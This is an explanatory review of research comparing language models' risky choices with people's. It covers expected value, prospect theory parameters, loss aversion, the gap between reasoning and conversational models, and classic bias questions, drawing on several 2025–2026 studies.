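Thomas and colleagues then used a neural network trained on the laboratory data to predict the online choices in choices13k. Its predictions improved most when they assumed that about 28% of the online participants guessed at random and the rest chose with extra noise. This assumption closed more than half of the accuracy gap between that network and one trained on choices13k. A model that looks far more rational than the people in this dataset might therefore look only somewhat more rational than people who are paying attention.

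At least some of people's departures from expected value are systematic, though. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automated search for formulas that predict people's choices in 8,931 of these problems. The best formula transforms both payoffs and probabilities nonlinearly, much as prospect theory does. It would have no advantage over expected value if the departures were only noise.

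### A goal in the prompt

In all three tasks, Liu and colleagues' prompts also included the goal of maximizing the dollars received, which pushed the models towards expected value. A model that multiplies payoffs by probabilities may be following that instruction, so the results don't show default behaviour in the strict sense.

The payment rule adds a complication because the bonus could not fall below zero. Suppose one option is an even chance of winning $40 or losing $60, and the other is a sure $0. The gamble has an expected value of −$10, so the expected-value rule rejects it. But if this round decides the bonus, a loss costs the participant nothing, so the gamble pays $2 on average and the sure option pays nothing. People who took such gambles may have understood the payment rule. The models' prompts mentioned the rule too, yet GPT-4o's predictions with reasoning hardly ever departed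 from expected value.

The wording of the prompt may affect predictions of human choices more than model size does. Zhu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, to reason as a psychological theorist and estimate the share of people choosing each option. Their prompt did not mention maximizing anything. Before any training on human choices, Qwen had a mean squared error of 0.069 on 1,462 problems from choices13k, compared with 0.128 for GPT-4o on Liu and colleagues' version of the task. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ. Qwen's error was still higher than the roughly 0.05 produced by guessing an even split every time.

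*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models maximized expected gains even without explicit instructions about the task. The researchers looked most closely at Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They offered it a choice between a sure amount and a chance of a larger one, and varied the numbers. The model switched abruptly from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble had the higher expected value. In the curve the researchers fitted to its choices, the value of money was almost proportional to the amount, and probabilities had nearly their stated weight.

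The same model, however, strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance with the same expected value. Psychologists call this ambiguity aversion and often find it in people. The expected-value rule gives no reason for this preference, so a model that follows the rule closely when given the probabilities can depart from it when it has to estimate them.

### Other gambles and newer models

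Not every experiment finds models closer to expected value than people are. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compares GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, with people who played a series of lottery games. When simulating these participants, both models avoided risk more than the real participants did, though o1-mini came somewhat closer to matching them. Prompts in Chinese, the participants' everyday language, made the match worse. Simulating a particular participant is a different task from choosing without a persona, so this result limits what we can conclude about simulations from Liu and colleagues' findings more than it contradicts those findings.

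In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and a group of people chose between sure amounts and gambles. Someone who always chose the option with the higher expected value would have gambled on 55% of trials (75% of those with only gains, 65% of those that mixed gains and losses, and 25% of those with only losses). The more advanced models tended to gamble more often. People gambled about as often as GPT-4 in one comparison and as GPT-4.1 in two others, but people and a model can gamble equally often without choosing the same gambles.

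*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a repeat, with later models, of Liu and colleagues' work on predicting the share of people who choose each option. It tested how well 45 models could predict the distribution of people's answers, using a benchmark built from 20 datasets, including choices13k. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than assuming that people choose every option equally often. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 across the whole benchmark. The leading models did best on opinion surveys and worse on tasks in which people choose an action, such as the gambles in choices13k.

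More reasoning did not improve the predictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 when it reasoned first, and GPT-4.1 fell from 34.6 to 33.1 with chain-of-thought prompting. Hu and colleagues suspect that written reasoning makes the predictions too rational to match people who rely on rules of thumb. That would fit the choices13k results, where reasoning moved predictions much more towards expected value than towards people's actual choices. Ge and colleagues studied how reasoning affects a model's own choices, which is a separate question, by comparing models with and without reasoning training.

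Hu and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning improved predictions when people mostly agreed and made them worse when people were divided. They measured division on a scale from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split, and the benefit disappeared at about 0.8. A 71–29 split, as in the $27 problem, scores 0.87, so tuning tends to make predictions worse even when the majority is that large.

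### Inferring what someone wants

In the gambling tasks, the models were given the payoffs and predicted the choice. Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse, giving models a choice and having them infer what the chooser likes. They adapted an experiment published by Jern and colleagues in 2017, in which participants saw 47 choices between bags of candy. The chosen bag always contained a particular candy, X, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked X. For example, choosing a bag with only X over a bag with two other candies is good evidence that the person likes X, but taking X when there is no other bag is no evidence.

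The normative standard here is Bayes' rule, applied to a chooser who usually but not always takes the best bag. If Uⱼ is the total utility of the candies in bag j, the chooser picks that bag with probability

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(Uₙ)]

If one of two bags is better by 1 unit of utility, the chooser takes it about 73% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the utilities that probably led to the observed choice. One version of the standard ranks the 47 choices by the expected utility of X given each choice.

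Liu and colleagues had the models judge all 1,081 possible pairs of choices and built a ranking from the results. GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with people's ranking when the model used reasoning, but only 0.65 when it did not. With reasoning, its ranking correlated 0.95 with the Bayesian ranking, compared with 0.98 for people's.

A second version replaced the candies with electric shocks. This version is harder because choosing one shock over two reveals little about which shock the person minds least. People's agreement with the same standard fell to 0.90 and GPT-4o's to 0.68, but GPT-4o's answers still correlated 0.87 with people's, so it departed from the standard partly in the same ways they did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model and people may share some rules of thumb.

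The two halves of the study are consistent if people expect others to be more rational than they really are. GPT-4o's inferences would then match what people assume about each other, even though its predictions don't match what people do. The candy experiment supports this only in part, because it involves no probabilities and the standard allows for mistakes. Expecting someone to take the bag she likes is a much weaker assumption than expecting her to maximize expected value.

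Liu and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), who found that people predicting others' choices between gambles expect those choices to be closer to risk-neutral than they are. There are no such human predictions for choices13k, so it is unknown whether people predicting choices in those 9,831 problems would lean towards expected value as heavily as GPT-4o did.

### Judging a simulation by how human it looks

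Researchers often check simulated people by asking human judges whether the behaviour seems believable. If the judges expect others to be rational, a simulation that is too rational can pass. Such judges would have no reason to doubt a simulated investor who takes the gamble with an expected value of $31.70 over a sure $27, but a crowd of these investors would badly misrepresent how a real crowd chooses.

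Plausibility can be a poor guide to which prompt will best predict people's choices. In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, with reasoning, to predict the choices of men and women of various ages, and then those of a monkey. Its predictions for the men and women correlated about 0.97 with expected value and between 0.53 and 0.55 with the real human choices. Its predictions for the monkey correlated less with expected value (0.87) and more with the human choices (0.63).

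Even informed judges may miss large differences in models' accuracy when they see only the models' explanations. Zhu and colleagues showed 20 volunteers, mostly researchers and graduate students, pairs of explanations of how people would choose between two gambles. One came from the original Qwen model and the other from a version trained on human choices, whose predictions had about a fifth as much error. The judges, who could not see the predictions, preferred the trained model's explanation in 61.5% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the original model's error fell from 0.069 to 0.021 when it used the trained model's reasoning in place of its own.

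Measured human shares are a better check, but a match with them can still mislead if it covers only one version of a problem. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) raises this concern with the St. Petersburg game. In a common form of the game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each toss adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, but people will pay only a modest sum to play. A model that bids $20 looks human, but if it also bids $20 when the game ends without a prize after ten tails, a version worth $10 on average, it probably gave a familiar answer to the original puzzle instead of assessing the risk.

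## Why reasoning models choose closer to expected value than conversational models

On choices13k, models that reasoned before answering gave answers much closer to expected value. Reasoning models work through a problem at length by default because their developers trained them to. Conversational models lack that training and usually answer straight away. Ge and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same gambles as their 360 human participants, and found that the two kinds differed so much that an average across all the models would describe neither.

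### Three pairs of gambles

The whole experiment rests on three pairs of options.

| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In the loss version the chooser loses these amounts instead of winning them. *Economicus* then switches to the other option in every pair.

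Ge and colleagues presented each pair in two ways. One stated the payoffs and their odds, and the other instead showed two lists of past payoffs drawn at random from the same gambles. Each list held 20 or 100 payoffs, with four different draws at each length. The researchers also swapped the order of the options, and asked for a letter alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. Each model therefore faced 324 different questions, while each person answered six.

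Of the 20 models, seven were widely used frontier models and seven were smaller open models, whose weights anyone can download. The other six were intermediate versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, saved at different stages of training, so the sample was less varied than 20 unrelated models would have been.

### Two clusters of models

The frontier models fell into two groups based on their choices. One group contained the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other contained GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational. The choices of any two models in the same group correlated above 0.8, compared with typically 0.6 or lower for models in different groups. All seven models now have successors.

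| Chooser | Correlation with *economicus* |
|---|---|
| Frontier reasoning models | 0.86 to 1 |
| Frontier conversational models | below 0.5 |
| People | 0.14 |

No frontier model resembled people closely. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models resembled people less than the conversational models did. The split between reasoning and conversational models remained after small changes to the opening words of the prompt. Across the eight models checked this way, the average correlation was 0.91 between pairs of reasoning models and 0.31 between a reasoning model and a conversational one.

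These correlations exaggerate some differences because there are so few gambles. When the prompt states the odds, *economicus* faces only six distinct choices, three with gains and three with losses. A model that agreed with *economicus* on five of them and always chose the other option on the sixth would have a correlation of 0.71 on those questions. Two such disagreements would lower it to between 0.33 and 0.45. Some of the choices also hardly matter. In the pair with 33% and 34% chances, the "wrong" option lowers the expected payoff by only about 1%. People's correlation of 0.14 is probably low partly because of which problems were used.

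People resembled the reasoning models in one respect, because the order of the options and the switch between gains and losses affected their answers much less than the conversational models' answers. But the consistency measure compares the share choosing an option under each wording, so a group that splits evenly every time gets a perfect score, as would a chooser who tossed a coin. It also misses people who switch answers in opposite directions, because their changes cancel out. Part of the human consistency may therefore reflect shares close to 50%.

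Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to *economicus*, but asking for a mathematical one often moved the conversational models away again. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed. On choices13k, by contrast, written reasoning moved GPT-4o almost all the way to expected value. One likely reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues had their models reason before answering, while Ge and colleagues' prompt asked for a letter "plus" an explanation. If a model writes the letter first, the explanation cannot affect its choice. Ge and colleagues did not test the two orders separately.

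### Stated odds and lists of past outcomes

People treat described risks and experienced risks differently. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) summarize the usual finding that people who learn about a gamble by playing it repeatedly choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. Prospect theory, which describes choices with stated odds, predicts that people give rare events too much weight. Ge and colleagues tested a simpler version of learning from experience, in which people and models read a finished list of payoffs without playing. They call the difference between choices from these lists and choices from stated odds the description-history gap.

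All the frontier models moved away from *economicus* and towards people when given lists instead of stated odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, and the conversational models a long way. The smaller, open reasoning models also had large gaps between the two formats, so reasoning training did much less to reduce the effect in them.

People, by contrast, chose more like *economicus* when they saw lists. Ge and colleagues think this is why the reasoning models were more similar to people in that condition.

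The length of the text probably doesn't cause the gap. A list of 100 payoffs fills only a small part of what these models can read at once, and many models chose more rationally with 100 payoffs than with 20. The conversational models seem to have trouble working out the odds or the average from the list.

A random list can also favour the option with the lower expected value. In 20 draws from the pair with 33% and 34% chances, the slightly worse option will have the higher average nearly half the time, and a chooser who averages each list correctly will pick it. The sensible choice between lists therefore depends on the sample, and picking the option with the lower expected value is not by itself an error.

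### Similar tastes, firmer choices

To find out why the groups differ, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices and to people's. The formula first gives each option a subjective value, u, using an exponent for payoffs and a weighting parameter γ for probabilities. It then turns the difference in value into a probability of choosing A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)]))

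The parameter β measures how consistently a chooser takes the better option. If A is better than B by 0.005, the chooser takes A 99% of the time at β = 1,000, about 62% of the time at β = 96, and half the time at β = 0.01. For questions with stated odds, Ge and colleagues fitted one β for gains and another for losses, and limited every parameter to between 0.01 and 1,000.

| Chooser | Exponent | γ | β, gains | β, losses |
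|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 | 857 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |

People and most models look much alike in their attitude to risk and their weighting of probabilities. The large differences are in β, which reflects how consistently they choose the option with the higher value under the formula. Reasoning models almost always chose that option, conversational models did so less reliably, and people choosing between losses did so only about half the time.

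On this reading, a reasoning model is "more rational" than people mainly because it acts on similar values much more consistently, and it may not value gambles any more sensibly. Consistent with this, *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* found that the models' choices became steadily less random from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, while their estimated risk aversion did not change significantly.

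However, a model's β describes how much one model's choices vary between calls, while the human β describes the choices of a crowd. Each person answered each question once, so a human β near zero could mean that people wavered, or that half of them firmly preferred one loss and half the other.

Similar parameters can also produce opposite preferences when two options are nearly tied. The 80% chance of 5,000 is worth about 0.5% more than the sure 3,500 under GPT-5.1's parameters, but about 0.8% less under people's. A difference of 0.02 in γ is enough to reverse the preference, so the two groups' tastes are less alike than the table suggests.

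Three pairs of gambles also give very imprecise estimates of the human values. The 95% interval for people's exponent runs from 0.32 to 3.59, which covers both strong risk aversion and strong risk seeking, and the interval for γ runs from 0.01 to 2.21. GPT-5.1's exponent of 0.87 lies outside its 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35. This can happen because quite different parameters produce the same choices on these pairs. For example, an exponent of 1.33 with a γ of 1.16 also favours the *economicus* option every time.

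The standard formula gives people an exponent of 0.04 and a γ of 0.13, so their tastes seem extreme and unlike any model's. There is good reason to distrust these values, because the formula has trouble separating loss aversion from decisiveness, but that doesn't establish that people and models share the same tastes. The difference between reasoning and conversational models is much firmer, since it appears in the raw choices and under both formulas.

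### What reasoning training changes

GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 differ in many ways besides reasoning, so comparing them cannot identify a cause. Open models allow closer comparisons, because developers often release conversational and reasoning versions of the same model. Ge and colleagues compared three such pairs. Each cell below gives β for the conversational version, then for the reasoning version.

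| Model family | Gains, stated odds | Losses, stated odds | Gains, lists | Losses, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 → 1,000 | 0.01 → 403 | 0.01 → 7 | 2.45 → 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 → 726 | 0.01 → 1,000 | 17 → 668 | 2.84 → 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 → 1,000 | 121 → 1,000 | 4.80 → 1,000 | 1.29 → 466 |

When the odds were stated, the reasoning version in all three model families was far more decisive and chose more like *Homo economicus*. When lists were used instead, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B improved little. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between reasoning and conversational models.

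Ge and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, may be the main source of the split between reasoning and conversational models. Their evidence comes from intermediate versions of Olmo 3. Its developers began with supervised fine-tuning, then trained the model to favour better answers over worse ones, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. After the first stage, the 7B reasoning model already had a β of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses, compared with 309 and 130 for the conversational model. The later stages had no systematic effect.

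The developers made the conversational Olmo-3-7B by training the fine-tuned reasoning version further, so comparing the two does not simply show a model before and after reasoning training. The conversational model had already learned from the reasoning examples, and its later conversational training seems to have weakened their effect. The later stages may also matter for lists, where the 7B reasoning model's β for gains rose from 22 after supervised fine-tuning to 1,000 after the next stage.

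The pairs also don't show which part of reasoning training matters. The two versions of a model learn from examples that differ in length, style and amount of mathematics. A reasoning model also writes more before it answers. It could therefore choose closer to expected value because it learned something about gambles, because it learned a habit of calculating, or because writing more gives it the chance to calculate.

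Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, report results that seem to conflict with this pattern. They gave six small open models randomly generated pairs of gambles and tried to predict the choices with many utility functions, including a straight line, which represents risk neutrality. The best function predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83% of those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 74% for the mathematical model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 60% for a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. If reasoning training reliably produced models that maximize expected payoff, the last two should have been the easiest to predict.

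Part of the conflict may come from the questions. Some of the pairs had equal expected values, which gave a strict payoff maximizer no basis for choosing between the options. The result still shows that a small model with reasoning training does not necessarily follow expected value, or any other simple rule, on every set of gambles.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without reasoning, so researchers can vary the reasoning without changing the training. Tak and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and also tested Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. They checked whether the models' choices satisfied the four axioms of expected utility. To test continuity, for example, they raised the chance of the better prize in steps of five percentage points and checked whether the model switched to the gamble only once.

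In every family, models that reasoned complied with the axioms more often than those that did not. Part of this difference comes from following instructions, because the tests of continuity and independence included an instruction to maximize money. The tests of completeness and transitivity did not always include a goal.

The gambling task in which Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely had no such instruction. Without reasoning, the models often gambled at about the same rate whether the gamble was worth up to 15% more than the sure amount or up to 15% less. Since the Qwen3 weights were the same with and without reasoning, the written reasoning itself must have made a difference, at least in a model trained to use it.

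*Late but Valuable* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a much newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, using problems about when to stop and act. In 1,200 final decisions, the model chose the optimal action 668 times with reasoning and 74 times without. The researchers detected no further gain from raising reasoning effort from low to medium or from medium to high, so most of the benefit seems to come from doing some calculation at all.

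Reasoning does not bring a model closer to the standard on every question. Besides avoiding unknown odds, Qwen3-4B asked for less to sell an object than it would pay to buy it, whereas people usually demand more to give something up. When it chose between money sooner and money later, it asked for less compensation as the delay grew, which makes little sense. Qwen3-8B asked for more as the delay grew. A simple calculation can't settle these questions as it can a gamble with stated odds.

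A model's written reasoning can also contradict its choice. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B wrote at length that it had no preferences and could not receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose $30.

### Emotion in the prompt

Tak and colleagues also tested whether emotion would affect these choices. In one method, the prompt told the model to play a person who felt an emotion such as fear or anger. In the other, they added a pattern associated with that emotion directly to the model's internal activity, without changing the prompt.

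The fear prompt made Qwen3-4B refuse nearly every gamble, however good, and the anger prompt made it accept more gambles, including some with a lower expected value than the sure amount. Fear usually makes people gamble less too, and anger makes them gamble more, but these effects are much weaker than in the model. With the internal method, the effects on the model were smaller and less reliable, and it still gambled more often when the gamble was worth more.

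Reasoning did not keep the model close to expected value when it was assigned an emotion. In the published examples, the model often treats the emotion as a fact about the problem and works out what a frightened person would choose. This model is therefore risk-neutral by default, but a short character description can make its choices more extreme than ordinary human behaviour.

### Newer models without extended reasoning

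The split between reasoning and conversational models may be narrowing. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 with their built-in reasoning turned off. The models chose between a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens of an imaginary currency and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers then estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it is indifferent between the two options.

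| Model | Certainty equivalent of the gamble |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.29 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.49 |

The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. A chooser who gambles when the alternative is a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10, which is a tie, gets an estimate of about 9.5. GPT-5.6 is therefore risk-neutral as far as this test can show. Models commonly take the sure amount in a tie. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most of the nine models gambled in only 11% to 38% of ties.

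These figures average over prompts that asked for an immediate answer and prompts that asked the model to explain its thinking first, so they include some written reasoning. Even so, newer models apparently depend less on their built-in reasoning to reach the expected-value answer. Reasoning training may have also moved their quick answers closer to expected value, but the newer models differ from the older ones in other ways.

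Recent models do not all converge on risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues tested four frontier models with reasoning at its default setting and found Claude Opus 5 more averse to risk than the others. Swapping the order of the options moved its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing all eleven sure amounts in one prompt, instead of separately, moved it by 1.46. Neither change moved the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. A developer's training choices can evidently matter as much as whether the model reasons.

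### Learning from feedback

Outside the laboratory, people often have to learn the odds as they go. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people at two universities in Xi'an, China, 120 for each of three tasks. Two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, and the others were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All five date from 2024 or early 2025.

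Every model was prompted to write its reasons before each choice, so this is not a clean test of reasoning models against conversational ones. In the gambling tasks, both people and models were also instructed to aim for a high score.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players chose 80 times from four decks of cards without being told the payoffs. Two decks paid large rewards but lost out in the long run because of heavy penalties. The other two paid less each time but more overall. In the last ten rounds, people chose the better decks 62% of the time, GPT-4o 71%, and the other four models at least 95%.

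The two good decks had the same expected payoff, and people used them about equally, but most models favoured one. Claude took 88% of its cards from the deck with rare, larger penalties, while o4-mini took 80% from the deck with frequent, smaller ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to how often penalties occur. But the models favoured different decks, so a model may instead settle on one good option and keep choosing it.

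A fitted learning formula suggests that the models also made more use of old results. Each round, the formula multiplies what the player has learned about a deck by a retention factor. This factor averaged 0.71 for people and 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1, so after ten rounds a result keeps about 3% of its influence on people and 80% on DeepSeek. Much of this difference could come from the models having a written record, because the prompt showed them every earlier choice and result, whereas people saw each result on its own page with a running total.

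In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players bet with known odds. They saw how many of ten boxes were red and how many were blue, guessed the colour of the box hiding the coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their points. All five models nearly always guessed the more common colour, and did so more reliably than people. Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek outscored people, GPT-4o matched them, and Gemini, which usually bet under 30% of its points, did worse.

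The bets differed more than the guesses. People bet around 25% when the boxes split 6 to 4 and raised their bets as the odds improved. The two reasoning models bet about 90% whatever the odds, which nearly maximizes the expected score. At 6 to 4, a bet of 95% multiplies the points by 1.95 with probability 0.6 and by 0.05 with probability 0.4, an average gain of 19%.

But losing that bet wipes out almost the entire score. A chooser whose utility is the logarithm of the score, a standard form of risk aversion, would bet 20% at 6 to 4 and 80% at 9 to 1. People's rising bets follow that pattern, so expected utility can justify them as well as it justifies the reasoning models' large, nearly constant bets. The reasoning models did better because the score rewarded risk neutrality. A fitted measure of choice consistency showed the same split that Ge and colleagues found: it averaged 49 for o4-mini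 and 125 for DeepSeek, compared with 16 for people and between 5 and 8 for the three conversational models.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players matched items by colour, shape or number and had to discover the rule from feedback. After eight correct answers in a row, the rule changed without warning. Four models made more correct matches than people. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only equalled people, even though the prompt let the models reread their own earlier reasoning and people had no such help. People mostly made scattered errors, while Claude, Gemini and o4-mini more often kept applying the old rule after it had changed.

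## Loss aversion, framing and the classic bias questions

Researchers measure loss aversion by offering a choice between a mixed gamble, which can end in a gain or a loss, and a guaranteed zero. Most of the language models tested in 2026 showed very little loss aversion in these choices. However, several older models gave typical human answers to famous questions about preferences, including one about a mixed gamble.

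### From accepted bets to λ

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, used a short ladder of bets. A fair coin toss wins $6 or loses an amount that rises from $2 to $7 in steps of $1, and the chooser accepts or refuses each bet. If value is proportional to money, a chooser is indifferent when λ times the loss equals the gain. Suppose someone accepts a possible loss of $4 and refuses one of $5. Their λ then lies between 6/5 = 1.2 and 6/4 = 1.5, and the estimate is the midpoint:

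λ = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.35

The steps are too coarse to measure a λ close to 1. Someone who follows expected value accepts a possible loss of $5, refuses one of $7 and is indifferent at $6. If they refuse the $6 bet, the estimate is (6/6 + 6/5) / 2 = 1.10. If they accept it, the estimate is (6/7 + 6/6) / 2 = 0.93. Any average between 0.93 and 1.10 may therefore reflect only how a chooser treats ties. GPT-4o scored 1.09 when it saw the bets with no other information. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a very minor loss-aversion bias, but a model that followed expected value and refused ties would score 1.10.

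The more common method fits prospect theory to many gambles of different sizes, with an extra parameter for decisiveness. A 2026 experiment with stock purchases shows that ties cause problems for this method too.

### Nine models in June 2026

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* reports λ for nine models. In each of 30 runs, each model made 90 choices between a 50/50 gamble and a sure amount, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. The prompt described the model as a participant in a decision-making study and asked which option it would prefer. The λ estimates use only the mixed gambles, while the other columns cover every type of gamble.

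| Model | λ | Took the gamble when its expected value was higher | Lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 83% | 54% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 73% | 21% | 23% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 100% | 0% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 94% | 10% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
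| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | 32% | 23% | 11% |

Every model's loss aversion coefficient is well below the usual human figures, which are 2.25 from Tversky and Kahneman's study of students and 1.96 from a 2024 meta-analysis.

The highest and lowest estimates come from the two models whose choices fit prospect theory worst. Llama 4 Maverick refused most gambles, both good and bad, and GPT-4o mini accepted more than half of the bad ones. Llama 4's estimate of 1.59 also applies only to £1 stakes, because its fitted exponents differ for gains and losses. At £10, the same formula gives a loss only about 1.16 times the weight of an equal gain. Estimates for the other seven models range from 1.03 to 1.19.

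Eight of the nine models usually took the sure option when expected values were equal. This caution is not necessarily loss aversion, since the ties included gambles with only gains, where λ has no effect, but it can still raise the estimate of λ. In the stock-purchase experiment, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 decided whether to buy a share that might rise or fall by given percentages. In three of the six versions, they bought whenever the possible rise was larger than the possible fall and never when the two were equal. The fitted λ was 1.106, but if value is proportional to the percentage, any λ from just above 1 to about 1.11 predicts the same choices. The researchers therefore do not interpret this estimate.

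The way the gambles were presented affected λ, but not enough to raise it to the usual human figures. In a fit that used all types of gamble, Kimi's λ was 1.07 with each gamble in a separate prompt, 1.18 when the prompt included its earlier answers and 1.28 with all the gambles in one prompt. GPT-5 nano's λ stayed between 1.00 and 1.04.

The models also rated how good or bad each outcome would feel, from −50 to +50. When they rated outcomes one at a time, most gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. People doing a similar task rated gains and losses about equally strongly. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi could compare outcomes, the difference mostly disappeared. The researchers found no robust evidence that the ratings helped explain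 which gambles the models took.

Researchers disagree about how loss-averse people are. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite a second meta-analysis, of 17 studies, that estimated λ at 1.31. They also cite Yechiam's reanalysis of the data behind the 1.96 estimate, which found a λ of 1.07 for gambles that had gains and losses of similar size and were not presented in order of size. The models are much less loss-averse than people if 1.96 is right, but they may hardly differ from people if 1.07 is closer to the truth for simple bets.

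### Six questions about preferences

Bini and colleagues gave their twelve models sixteen textbook questions in all. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and none had training in extended reasoning. Six of the questions concern preferences:

- **Gains and losses:** the 1,000/2,000 problem, in which most people take the sure gain but gamble on the loss.
- **Mixed bet:** an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, which people tend to refuse.
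- **Small chances:** a 0.1% chance of winning $5,000 or a sure $5, then the same choice with losses. People tend to gamble on the gain and accept the sure loss.
- **Shopping trip:** a five-minute drive to save $5 on a calculator. People are more willing to make the trip if the calculator costs $15 than if it costs $125.
- **Two urns:** a $20 bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from one with an unknown mix, then the same bet on black. People tend to choose the known mix both times.
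- **Delay:** $100 today or $110 tomorrow, then $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. Many people take the earlier money only in the first pair.

The table shows how the largest model from each company answered, with "other" for answers that were neither rational nor human-like.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | 100% human-like | 100% human-like | 100% human-like | 100% rational |
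| Mixed bet | 100% rational | 66% human-like | 88% human-like | 100% rational |
| Small chances | 92% rational | 100% other | 100% other | 28% rational, 72% other |
| Shopping trip | 81% human-like | 100% other | 100% human-like | 100% human-like |
| Two urns | 100% human-like | 100% human-like | 100% human-like | 100% human-like |
| Delay | 100% rational | 100% human-like | 100% human-like | 93% human-like |

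Gemini gave mostly human-like answers to five questions, Claude to four, and GPT-4 and Llama to three each. Taken together, however, the answers do not fit the preferences that prospect theory describes. With Tversky and Kahneman's median values, a 0.1% chance of a gain has a weight of about 1.4%, so a 0.1% chance of $5,000 is valued well above a sure $5. None of the four models gave the human-like pair of answers to that question even once.

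The mixed bet is also a poor measure of how strong a model's loss aversion is. If value is proportional to money, a model with any λ above 1.1 will refuse the bet, so one with a λ of 1.15 gets the same label as one with a λ of 2.25. GPT-4 and Llama accepted the bet every time, which fits the low estimates for later models.

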